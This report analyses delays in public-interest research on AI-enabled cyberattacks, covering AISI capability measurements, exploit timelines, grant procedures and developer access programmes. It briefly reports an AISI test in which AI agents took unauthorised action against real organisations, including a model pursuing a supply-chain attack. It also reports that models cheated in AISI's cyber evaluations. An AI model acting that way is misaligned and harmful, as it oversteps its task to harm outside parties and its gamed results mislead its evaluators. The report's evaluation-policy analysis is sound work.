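# How public-interest research organisations can respond faster to emerging AI threats

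## Who does this research and how its response time is measured

Public-interest research on AI threats studies the harm that AI systems make possible or might cause on their own, to inform the public and governments rather than to sell or defend a product. University groups, non-profit evaluators, think tanks and public institutes do this research. Much of it is independent evaluation, in which people who do not work for a model's developer test the model. They most often test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

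The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produces some of the most widely used measurements of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. It was the first such institute in any country when Britain founded it in late 2023. The United States, Canada, Japan and France now have their own, and Germany approved one in June 2026, according to the country survey in the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). Outside government, the non-profit METR measures how long a software task AI models can finish alone. Universities and think tanks do more of the work of combining findings. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew its writers from universities such as Oxford and MIT, think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and small non-profits.

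Governments are the main users of this research. AISI passes its results to bodies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which turns them into advice for businesses. Bengio and colleagues say officials face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Faster research shortens the time officials spend in this dilemma but does not remove it.

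Security companies also publish much of what is known about actual attacks. Their work falls outside the definition of public-interest research because they sell protection and have an interest in how large the danger looks, but public-interest researchers depend heavily on their attack counts.

AI safety, AI security and cybersecurity overlap, but mostly separate communities work on them. AI safety concerns how an AI system behaves and whether it does what its makers and users intend. AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and misuse and, in a wider sense reflected in the work of Britain's AISI, also studying attacks that people carry out with AI. Cybersecurity is the older field of protecting computers, networks and data, and its practitioners tend to see AI as one more step in a familiar kind of attack. An incident at AISI in 2026 involved all three. During a routine cyber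 test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they obtain from someone else. AI safety researchers study why a model would go beyond its task, and AI security researchers study how to contain such a model during a test. For the people and organisations targeted, the incident was an ordinary cybersecurity problem.

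### The seven stages of a response

Response time is the time from the first sign of a threat until the people who must act have usable evidence. It has seven stages.

1. Noticing the threat. Someone sees a first sign, such as a jump in a test score, a strange entry in a server log or a complaint from a victim.
2. Deciding to study it. A researcher or a director judges that the sign deserves attention and puts other work aside.
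3. Getting money. The team applies for a grant and waits, or it draws on core funding, which pays for an organisation's staff and running costs and is not tied to one project. Some funders offer rapid-response grants, which they decide in days or weeks through a shortened review.
4. Getting access and permission. The team needs the model, the data and the computing power, and it needs to know that the work will not end in a lawsuit or a closed account. A legal safe harbour is a promise to that effect for good-faith researchers who follow stated rules.
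5. Doing the study.
6. Checking it. Colleagues, outside reviewers or the developer look for mistakes. With AI models this takes more than a second look at the statistics: AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not mean what it seems to mean.
7. Delivering it. The evidence reaches the people who must act, perhaps as a briefing, a private warning or a preprint (a paper that its authors make public before peer review).

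Real cases rarely follow the list in order. A team with core funding can start its study while an application for more money is pending, and a team that already has access to a model has in effect finished the fourth stage before the threat appears. When stages run side by side, the slowest one determines how long they take together. Cutting a five-month wait for money to two weeks doesn't speed up the response if the team spends the same five months waiting for a developer to open an account.

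The starting point is the least certain part of measuring response time. The first sign of a threat is often easy to recognise only in hindsight, and choosing a later or earlier sign can make the same response look fast or slow. Publication is also a poor endpoint, because officials may have had the evidence for weeks by then or may not learn of it until long afterwards.

### Coordinated disclosure

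Delivering evidence is hardest when it concerns a flaw in a product, because the same details help both defenders and attackers. The usual solution is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the product's maker privately, then keeps quiet while the maker works on a fix. The finder can publish once the fix is out or an agreed delay, commonly 90 days, has passed. If the maker does nothing, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. The response can be quick even when the public hears of the flaw months later, because the maker, who has to act first, has had the evidence from the start.

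AI strains the practice in two ways, one of which is the volume of findings. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found 23,019 possible flaws. The security company VulnCheck tracked these findings and reported in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that they had led to 126 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. More than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline without any new disclosure from Anthropic.

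The other strain is the speed at which flaws can now be exploited. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about, but whose AI agents could still find a way to exploit it before the public fix came out. If a rumour is enough, a period of secrecy protects users far less than it used to. The fix also provides a clue, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November on an AI framework built for that purpose. For a public-interest researcher, a long embargo has therefore become riskier, and publishing at the moment of the fix no longer gives users much of a head start.

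### How AISI measures the pace of the threat

In 2023, the best AI models could complete cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In AISI's tests in 2025, they began to complete expert tasks, which typically require ten or more years of experience. AISI also uses a finer measure called the cyber task horizon. This is the length of cyber task that a model can complete alone at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need.

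AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. AISI tests models on self-contained exercises in which they must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. The length of an exercise is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempts the exercises with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI then uses the model's success rates on shorter and longer exercises to estimate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

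AISI estimates how fast horizons are growing by fitting an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which saw the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That estimate does not cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came later and were both well above either trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

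Other groups have arrived at similar numbers. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks, a broader skill, had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Peters (2025), an independent researcher, had already estimated about five months in June 2025, using five existing sets of tests and a single attempt per task. Their agreement gives some reassurance about the order of magnitude, but less than it appears to, because all of these estimates rely on human working time as the measure, and any fault in that measure would affect them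 all.

### Limits of the measure

The most immediate problem is that the exercises have become too easy. AISI's longest one takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything, nobody can tell how long a task would have to be before its success rate fell, so the upper end of the estimate is close to guesswork. AISI also has few human timings for these long exercises, so the top of the scale rests on the least evidence. In a note, METR (2026) makes the more general point that many comparisons with human performance stop being useful as models get very good.

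The token budget matters as much as the exercises. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that with 50 million tokens per task, the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a tight budget cuts off the tasks that would show a long horizon. Newer models also make better use of a large budget, and for models from the preceding year the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper slope divides the doubling time by 1.6, which, purely as an illustration, would reduce the 4.7-month figure to about 2.9 months.

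These two faults mostly hide capability, but another exaggerates it. The exercises cover only some of the skills that an attack requires, and even AISI's larger simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that needs several easily detected attempts can pass such a test and still fail against a company that watches its network.

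### From published flaw to attack

The pace looks different when measured by real attacks, usually as the time between a software flaw's publication and its first known exploitation. The newest figures contradict each other, and much of the contradiction seems to arise because organisations count different things.

VulnCheck looked at 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93%. The sample includes flaws that had been public for years before anyone was seen exploiting them, which lengthens the median.

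Rapid7, another security company, reports much shorter times. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* gives its median for 2025 as 5 days, down from 8.5, and its mean as 28.5 days, down from 61. But Rapid7 measures up to the date when the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited ones, and that list is selective. CISA had listed 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy machines. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, the company's figure for exploitation starting within a week was 71% in the third quarter of 2026.

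Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average time from a fix's release to exploitation as 63 days in 2018. Google's 2026 report puts the mean at about minus seven days, which is possible because some attackers use a flaw before any fix exists. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, interprets the negative mean as evidence that exploitation typically comes before the fix. The mean alone cannot show this, because a few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months would be enough to pull it below zero.

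*L'IA fait changer d'échelle les menaces cyber* (Saillofest, 2026) cites International Monetary Fund data showing that attackers had struck by the day of disclosure in just over 50% of cases in 2025 and more than 70% in 2026, though the 2026 data are partial. VulnCheck's share for what sounds like the same measure is a third as large and falling, so the two are very unlikely to cover the same set of flaws. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reported in September that Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation during 2026 to the quick use of flaws already made public, not to a surge in previously unknown ones.

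None of these numbers can safely be taken as the time that researchers have, but all the medians are shorter than three months. Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). A warning that comes some weeks after the first attacks is late, but it can still reach many organisations before they have patched the flaw.

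### What a wait for money means

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*w*/*d*) during a wait of *w* months. Waits of five and twelve months are useful examples. One American funder told the Paris Peace Forum that five months was the best case from call for proposals to payment. A team that has just missed an annual call, the most common kind, waits roughly twelve months for the next one. Reviewing its proposal then takes more time.

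| Wait for money | Growth if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | about 1.5 times | about 2.1 times |
| 12 months | about 2.8 times | about 5.9 times |

Suppose a team designs a study around a model with a horizon of 16 minutes. At the faster pace, the best models will manage tasks of about 33 minutes by the time funding arrives if it takes five months, and about an hour and a half if it takes twelve. By then, every new model may solve the test exercises that were demanding when the team wrote its proposal.

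The five-month wait for a grant can also be compared with the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor use or withdraw access. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as preparation time for defenders, and a team that waits five months for its grant could use up most or all of it before starting work. AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.

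This arithmetic supports only a narrow conclusion. Capability increases in steps, when developers release models, so a given five months may bring no change or a very large one. Studies also age at different rates, rather than losing half their value each time the horizon doubles. A sound test method or a description of how criminals work may remain valid for years, while a ranking of current models is out of date within a few months.

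A horizon 5.9 times as long does not mean 5.9 times as much harm, because attackers also need a motive, a target and a way to profit, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. VulnCheck found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen steeply. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI, attackers are known to have used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Google's count of exploited flaws did rise, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, but it is growing far more slowly than the horizon. Evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after the event, so the counts for 2026 will probably rise. The counts also don't measure damage, and one flaw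 in a hospital's systems can do more harm than a hundred in little-used website plugins.

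## The view that grant procedures cause most of the delay

A research team that must win a grant before starting a study will start late, however good the team is, and every later stage will run late too. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings governments, companies and experts together on international problems, made the fullest case for this view in a July 2026 white paper written with the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA).

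The two organisations argue that philanthropic funders designed their AI safety grants for dangers that seemed years away and involved no opponent changing tactics from week to week. Slow, careful selection suited research on those dangers. But AI-enabled attacks change with each generation of models, and attackers presumably follow the changes closely. Researchers told them that threat scenarios had gone out of date while the researchers were still preparing their projects. AISI sharply revised its estimate of the doubling time within three months, which is less time than most funders take to decide on a grant.

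The Forum and CeSIA list grants as one cause of delay but do not claim that they cause most of it. They also list restricted access to models and shortages of computing power and of people who know both AI and security, and they concede that a shorter grant cycle would not be enough. They report complaints from researchers that newer models had overtaken the baselines of their evaluations before they had final results. This problem has little to do with grants, since it can happen to a team that had its money from the start.

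### The consultation behind the white paper

The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA held a roundtable in Paris in February 2026 and collected written answers until 19 May. Their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026) asked public agencies, foundations and other funders 23 open questions, many with several parts. The questions included how long each funder typically took from call to payment, which bottlenecks it could realistically shorten, what share of applications succeeded, and whether it had tried awarding grants in under 30 days. Researchers at universities, think tanks, government agencies and civil society groups received a separate form with 19 questions, including whether the threat had ever shifted significantly during a funded project.

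Funders and researchers in ten countries took part. The white paper does not give the number of respondents, the response rate or how many people reported each obstacle, so a complaint that "researchers describe" could come from three people or from thirty. Respondents were volunteers who could skip any question, and people with a grievance about funding had more reason than others to respond. The organisers promised to use answers only in combined or anonymous form unless a respondent agreed otherwise, which probably made funders more candid but prevents anyone from checking their statements against their records.

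The wording may also have influenced the answers. Before the first question, funders read that the conditions attached to research funding often make the shortage of resources worse. The researchers' form listed "dysfunctions" in funding among the things it was meant to diagnose. Neither form included a question about how a finished project's time was divided among getting money, getting access, doing the study and checking it. Without that information, we can't tell which stage causes most of the delay.

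The organisers also stand to gain from this diagnosis. They want funders and researchers to join a new network, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC), and a finding that funders are slow and poorly coordinated is a good argument for joining. The complaints may still be true, but these interests make the consultation a better guide to what kinds of obstacle exist than to how common they are or how long they last.

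### From call to payment

A competitive grant begins with a call for proposals, usually annual, and the team then has to write its proposal. *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* (Herbert et al., 2013) surveyed Australian medical researchers and estimated that a new proposal took 38 working days to prepare, close to two months of one person's time.

The funder's staff then screen the applications and remove those that are incomplete, ineligible or off topic. For the rest, they look for outside reviewers who know the field, have no stake in the result and are willing to do the work. This is harder in a small field, where many qualified people may have applied for the same money. A panel then compares the proposals and their reviews. It usually considers a whole round together, so one late reviewer can hold up applicants whose reviews came in on time.

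At a foundation, the board may have to approve the panel's or staff's choice, and boards meet on a fixed calendar. The contract and payment come after approval. Payments abroad can take longer, partly because US tax rules require a private foundation either to establish that a foreign recipient is equivalent to an American charity or to supervise how it spends the money.

The white paper doesn't give separate durations for these steps. The only total it gives is five months, one anonymous representative's estimate of the American philanthropy's best case. The typical case is presumably longer. "We don't move as quickly as we would like," the representative said, and named board approval and payment as the bottlenecks, particularly payment to organisations outside the United States. The organisers asked every funder for its typical time but unfortunately published only this answer.

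Public funders can be slower. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, allows up to five months from the call deadline to tell applicants the result and up to eight months from that deadline to sign the grant agreement. These limits do not include the time applicants spend writing their proposals.

Waiting for the next call can delay funding as much as the review does. If a funder issues one call a year and takes five months from call to payment, a threat that appears on a random day will come an average of six months before the next call. The average wait for money is therefore eleven months, and the longest is seventeen. If cyber task horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow about fivefold in eleven months. Issuing four calls a year would cut the average wait to six and a half months. Keeping the annual call but halving the funder's processing time would cut it only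 to eight and a half.

### Why work between two fields fares worse

A rejected team normally has to wait for another call, so anything that lowers a proposal's chances also lengthens the expected wait. Research on AI-enabled attacks draws on both AI security and cybersecurity, and there is good evidence that, in general, proposals spanning several fields are less likely to be funded.

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary Research Has Consistently Lower Funding Success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, a single national scheme that covers every discipline. They could compare success rates directly because the data included rejected proposals. They measured how interdisciplinary each proposal was with a method from ecology that accounts for how evenly a proposal is divided among fields and how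 far apart those fields are. The more interdisciplinary the proposal, the less likely it was to win funding, even after they allowed for the number of collaborators, the main research field and the type of institution.

The study could not establish that reviewers were wrong. Projects that combine distant fields may be harder to plan well, and some may have deserved rejection. The Forum and CeSIA point out that the disadvantage is weaker where funders don't organise assessment by discipline, and they infer that the problem is how proposals are framed and which panel receives them. That is plausible, but it is less clear how large the disadvantage is for proposals that combine AI and computer security. Both usually count as parts of computer science, so a purely technical proposal would rate as only mildly interdisciplinary on the Australian measure. A proposal that also needed criminologists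 or specialists in hospital equipment would rate much higher.

More specifically, respondents said that calls tend to concern either the technical development of AI or the running of cyber defences, and that reviewers from one side apply criteria that do not fit the other. A representative of a public agency in Türkiye said that promising projects had been dismissed because of mismatched expertise. Other respondents said that funders had judged their work too applied for a research grant and too immature for an implementation grant. A science funder may see a simulated hospital network for testing AI attackers as engineering, while a security agency may see nothing in it that a hospital could install next year. Such a project can go through two full rounds of review and be rejected in both, even if no reviewer thinks it is bad.

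Some applicants told the consultation that they adapt their research to funders' priorities instead of the gaps they think matter most. Measures of delay don't capture this effect, because the team gets its grant and delivers on time while the question it thought most urgent remains unstudied. Reviewers also tend to become more cautious as success rates fall, which favours established methods over first attempts at new problems.

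Chance also has a large effect on the outcome. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, then compared the scores and written comments each application received. They found no agreement among reviewers on the quality of an application, or on how many strengths and weaknesses should correspond to a given score. The result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

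The study measured agreement only about good proposals, since all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, some only after resubmission. Reviewers might have agreed much more about a set that included weak proposals. The study also compared individual judgements, which a panel discussion can change. Still, funders with many more good proposals than money have to rank the good ones, and the study suggests that additional months of review may do little to help them do so.

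The Forum and CeSIA doubt that a special call for research on AI-enabled attacks would achieve much alone. They cite a 2026 study by the Research on Research Institute, which found that themed programmes change the direction of research gradually and by about as much as untargeted funding does. New money also tends to strengthen the networks of collaborators already in a field. If an AI safety foundation announces a call on cyberattacks, for example, most of the people who hear about it and know how to apply will be AI safety researchers.

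### Who pays for the research

The available money comes mainly from a few foundations, most of them American or British, and most of it belongs clearly to one field or the other. The figures below, collected by the Forum, mix pledges, completed spending and expected awards, so they show rough scale and cannot be added together.

| Funder or programme | Amount | Period | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
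| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $330 million | total by 2023 | Reducing AI risk |
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety call | about $40 million, expected | 2025 | Technical AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $204 million, including gifts it advised on | to June 2026 | Reducing AI risk |
| FTX's research fund | about $30 million committed | nine months, ending 2022 | AI safety |
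| Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative | $160 million | 2014–2023 | Cybersecurity policy and institutions |
| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | $100 million pledged | from 2022 | Civic cyber defence, mainly in the US |
| Common Good Cyber Fund | at least $3.5 million, expected | 2026 awards | Non-profit cybersecurity organisations |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | initial commitments, 2023 | AI safety, including cyber risks |
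| Hewlett Foundation's Emerging Technology and Security Initiative | $100 million pledged | 2026–2031 | Technology and security, including AI threats to infrastructure |

Cybersecurity and AI safety each lost a major source of money within about a year. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a fund that had committed some $30 million to AI safety projects since it opened earlier that year. Grantees suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was ready to take them on. The Hewlett Foundation had set up its Cyber Initiative in 2014 because hardly any foundation supported work on cybersecurity. It closed the programme as planned in 2023, but this still left a gap. One observer had described Hewlett as among the only funders of any consequence in the field.

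The funding that replaced it was smaller. Craig Newmark Philanthropies concentrates on protecting American infrastructure and communities. The Common Good Cyber Fund, which began in 2025, pools money from that foundation and the foreign ministries of Britain, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Australia. It aims to keep existing cybersecurity non-profits going, which is useful but doesn't pay for many new studies of AI. The AI Safety Fund is more relevant to AI, but its contributors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a researcher who wants to test their models may prefer money from elsewhere.

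Hewlett returned in July 2026 with its five-year programme, which has protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats as a core priority. Its budget of $20 million a year is larger than the old initiative's average of about $16 million, but it also covers topics other than AI and cyberattacks. The programme is too recent to tell whether it pays grants quickly.

Governments fund less outside research than their announcements suggest, because several have set up institutes to do research themselves and given them no money for outsiders. Japan's AI safety institute commissions no external research, and Germany's new one has no plans to fund any so far. The US government's evaluation institute tests models, some of them in classified settings, while open university research depends mainly on the National Science Foundation, whose budget is under pressure. Italy has set aside up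 to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but as venture capital for companies.

Canada and Britain pay for outside research. Canada's research council and its signals-intelligence agency jointly fund publishable work on secure and safe AI, through multi-year projects costing several million dollars each. Britain has one of the most developed sets of public AI safety grants. Some are open to foreign researchers, but the first round of the largest scheme has closed. The European Commission promised research money in a July 2026 action plan on AI and cybersecurity. When the white paper appeared, the Commission had not decided whether independent researchers would get any of it.

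The small number of funders slows the response when an application is refused. A cancer researcher turned down by one agency can try several others, but a team studying AI-enabled attacks may have only two or three realistic choices, each with its own calendar and its own view of which subjects qualify. Funders told the consultation that they coordinate only ad hoc, so nobody makes sure that one call opens when another closes.

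### The ratio of four hundred to one

The white paper's best-known number is probably its spending ratio. The Forum and CeSIA write that for every $400 investors put into advancing AI capabilities each year, roughly one dollar of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research, and almost none of that dollar goes to work on cyberattacks.

The Forum's ratio of 400 to one understates the difference between its own two figures. The smaller figure, about $200 million a year, comes from a 2025 book chapter on philanthropy by Campos and Schiff. The larger, "of the order of hundreds of billions of dollars per year", comes from Stanford University's *2026 AI Index Report*. Four hundred times $200 million is $80 billion, but "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which would make the ratio at least 1,000 to one.

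On the other hand, the smaller figure counts only philanthropy. It omits government money, such as the budget of Britain's AISI, and what AI companies spend on the safety and security of their own models. Including these would narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot. There is a case for leaving out companies' own research because it does not count as public-interest research, but that reason doesn't apply to AISI.

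The ratio has little bearing on speed, however it is calculated, because a poorly funded field can still pay its grants within a month and a rich one can take a year. The Forum and CeSIA more or less accept this when they write that the problem is less a shortage of money than the way funders allocate it. They support that claim with the grant steps and the gap between the two fields, and the ratio mainly adds rhetorical force.

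### What slow review is for

Defenders of the usual procedure argue that peer review makes public spending defensible, a serious argument that the white paper includes. An agency that funds one laboratory and refuses another has to be able to explain why, and a ranking by independent experts is a much better explanation than the director's preference. Outside review also makes it harder to favour friends. In this field, some proposals involve building tools that could help attackers, and reviewers may notice a danger that the applicants have overlooked.

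The work of Pier and colleagues weakens this answer but does not refute it. If reviewers cannot agree on which good proposals are best, the ranking is less accurate than it looks. A procedure can still be fair when its results depend partly on luck, as long as everyone faces the same rules and nobody can buy a better place. Some funders accept luck openly. The Volkswagen Foundation, for instance, has drawn lots among proposals that passed a quality threshold.

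The American philanthropy's explanation for its delay is more awkward for the defenders. Its representative blamed the board and the payment process and did not mention peer review. A board has legitimate reasons to approve large grants itself, but it could approve a budget in advance and let staff decide on individual awards. A foundation could also complete its legal checks on likely foreign recipients before any emergency. Neither change would shorten expert review. Public agencies have less freedom, but they too could issue calls more often while keeping every step of the review.

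Grant procedures therefore seem to cause avoidable delay for teams that need new money for each study, and the delay is long compared with the pace of AI. The consultation does not show whether they cause most of the delay, because it produced one estimate of how long a grant takes, five months, and none for access, permission or the study itself. A faster grant would also do little for a team that has core funding or is still waiting for access to a model.

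### The promised roadmap

The Forum and CeSIA intended their white paper to start a longer project. They promised a research roadmap that funders and researchers would agree on and revise as the field changed, and planned to present it first at the Paris Peace Forum's annual meeting in November 2026. Funders and researchers were also to look for ways to pay for urgent work across the two fields, including allocating money faster and reviewing proposals more consistently. The Forum argues that funders have to try such changes together, because one foundation's new procedure would barely change where most proposals end up.

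CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* reported that one of INTAiC's main goals at its July launch was to form an international coalition of governments and businesses that could respond quickly to AI-related threats.

The meeting took place on 10 and 11 November, according to the European Commission's *Paris Peace Forum 2026* (2026). No public copy of the roadmap had been found by early December, and it is unclear whether the organisers presented one at the meeting. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* announced that INTAiC would also present an index of AI-enabled cyber threats there. That index is part of INTAiC's separate work on documenting attacks and would not show funders which research to support. Without a published roadmap, outsiders cannot tell which questions funders and researchers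 consider most urgent, or whether any funder has agreed to pay faster.

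## The view that access to models and legal permission cause most of the delay

A research team that has funding may still be unable to start. To test how well a new model can attack computer networks, for example, the team needs access to the model, preferably in a version that does not refuse the task. It may also need records that only the developer holds, enough computing power for hundreds of test runs, and permission from the developer, the team's university and sometimes an ethics board. If waiting for these causes most of the delay, faster grants will do little to reduce it.

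The Paris Peace Forum found that access to the most capable models had improved mainly for a few national bodies and approved evaluators. Other researchers depend on arrangements that developers can withdraw. Anthropic publishes target times for decisions on access to its most restricted models, and these can be roughly compared with the time funders take to decide on grants.

### Levels of access

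*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, outsiders can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and lets outsiders fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). White-box access gives them a full view and lets them change the model's internal states. Research on cyberattacks also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on and whether the developer shares what it knows about misuse.

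| Access | What it allows | Who gets it | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Testing the released product with its safeguards on | Anyone with an account | Minutes |
| Interface with lowered safeguards | Testing attack skills that the public product refuses to show | Users and organisations that the developer approves | Days to weeks, where the developer gives a target |
| Model internals | Looking for hidden abilities, retraining the model | The developer's staff and, rarely, outside evaluators; anyone, for open-weight models | Depends on negotiation; for open-weight models, the time of a download |
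| Usage and incident data | Learning what attackers actually do with the model | The developer and those it chooses to tell | No regular procedure |

Researchers can get access to a model's public interface quickly, but testing through it can give a badly misleading picture of the model's cyber skills. In an internal OpenAI test, the restricted model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Much of that gap presumably comes from refusals rather than a lack of skill. A researcher with an ordinary account would therefore mostly measure refusals, and a government would learn little from the results about what a criminal could do with the model after getting around those refusals.

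Access to a model's internals can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It also saves test runs, because researchers who can see the probability of each answer do not have to estimate it by repeating the question. Outside evaluators of closed models seldom have this access. Even when developers invite them to test a model before release, they often have little time with it. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that no outsider has tested.

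Usage and incident data are the hardest to get. A developer may see in its logs that a gang is using its model to write ransomware, but outsiders will learn of this only if the developer tells them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance among measures for AI security. They meant sharing among AI companies, other industries and governments, so university researchers might still see little of this information.

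### The approved-user programmes of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to reserve their strongest cyber models for users they had approved. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI chose to admit more people and check them more closely. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes how its programme started earlier in the year, with an invitation-only route for security researchers who wanted the most permissive models. In April OpenAI added levels that gave users stronger capabilities if they passed stricter identity checks.

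Anthropic extended its Project Glasswing programme to about 150 more organisations in June. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). This is a sensible way to choose whom to protect first, but it does not identify who could best study the danger. Anthropic named safety testers only among the groups it hoped to add later.

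Both companies now have regular application procedures. The table gives the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company reorganised in October, and of OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, checking flaws, responding to attacks | Two days |
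| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attack tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on critical infrastructure | None; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Analysing malware, checking flaws and fixes | None given |
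| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised attack tests, research on flaws | None given |

For a team that qualifies, a wait of two weeks, or even two months, is much shorter than the five months a grant takes at best. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, while a rejected grant applicant may have to wait a year for the next call.

However, many independent researchers do not qualify for the tier they need. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company, though OpenAI makes some exceptions. That tier covers defensive work, but studying what attackers could do with a model usually requires having the model attack something. OpenAI's lowest tier also keeps the standard safeguards on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's most specialised model, which it launched in November and describes in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires a separate approval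 on top of Daybreak Red.

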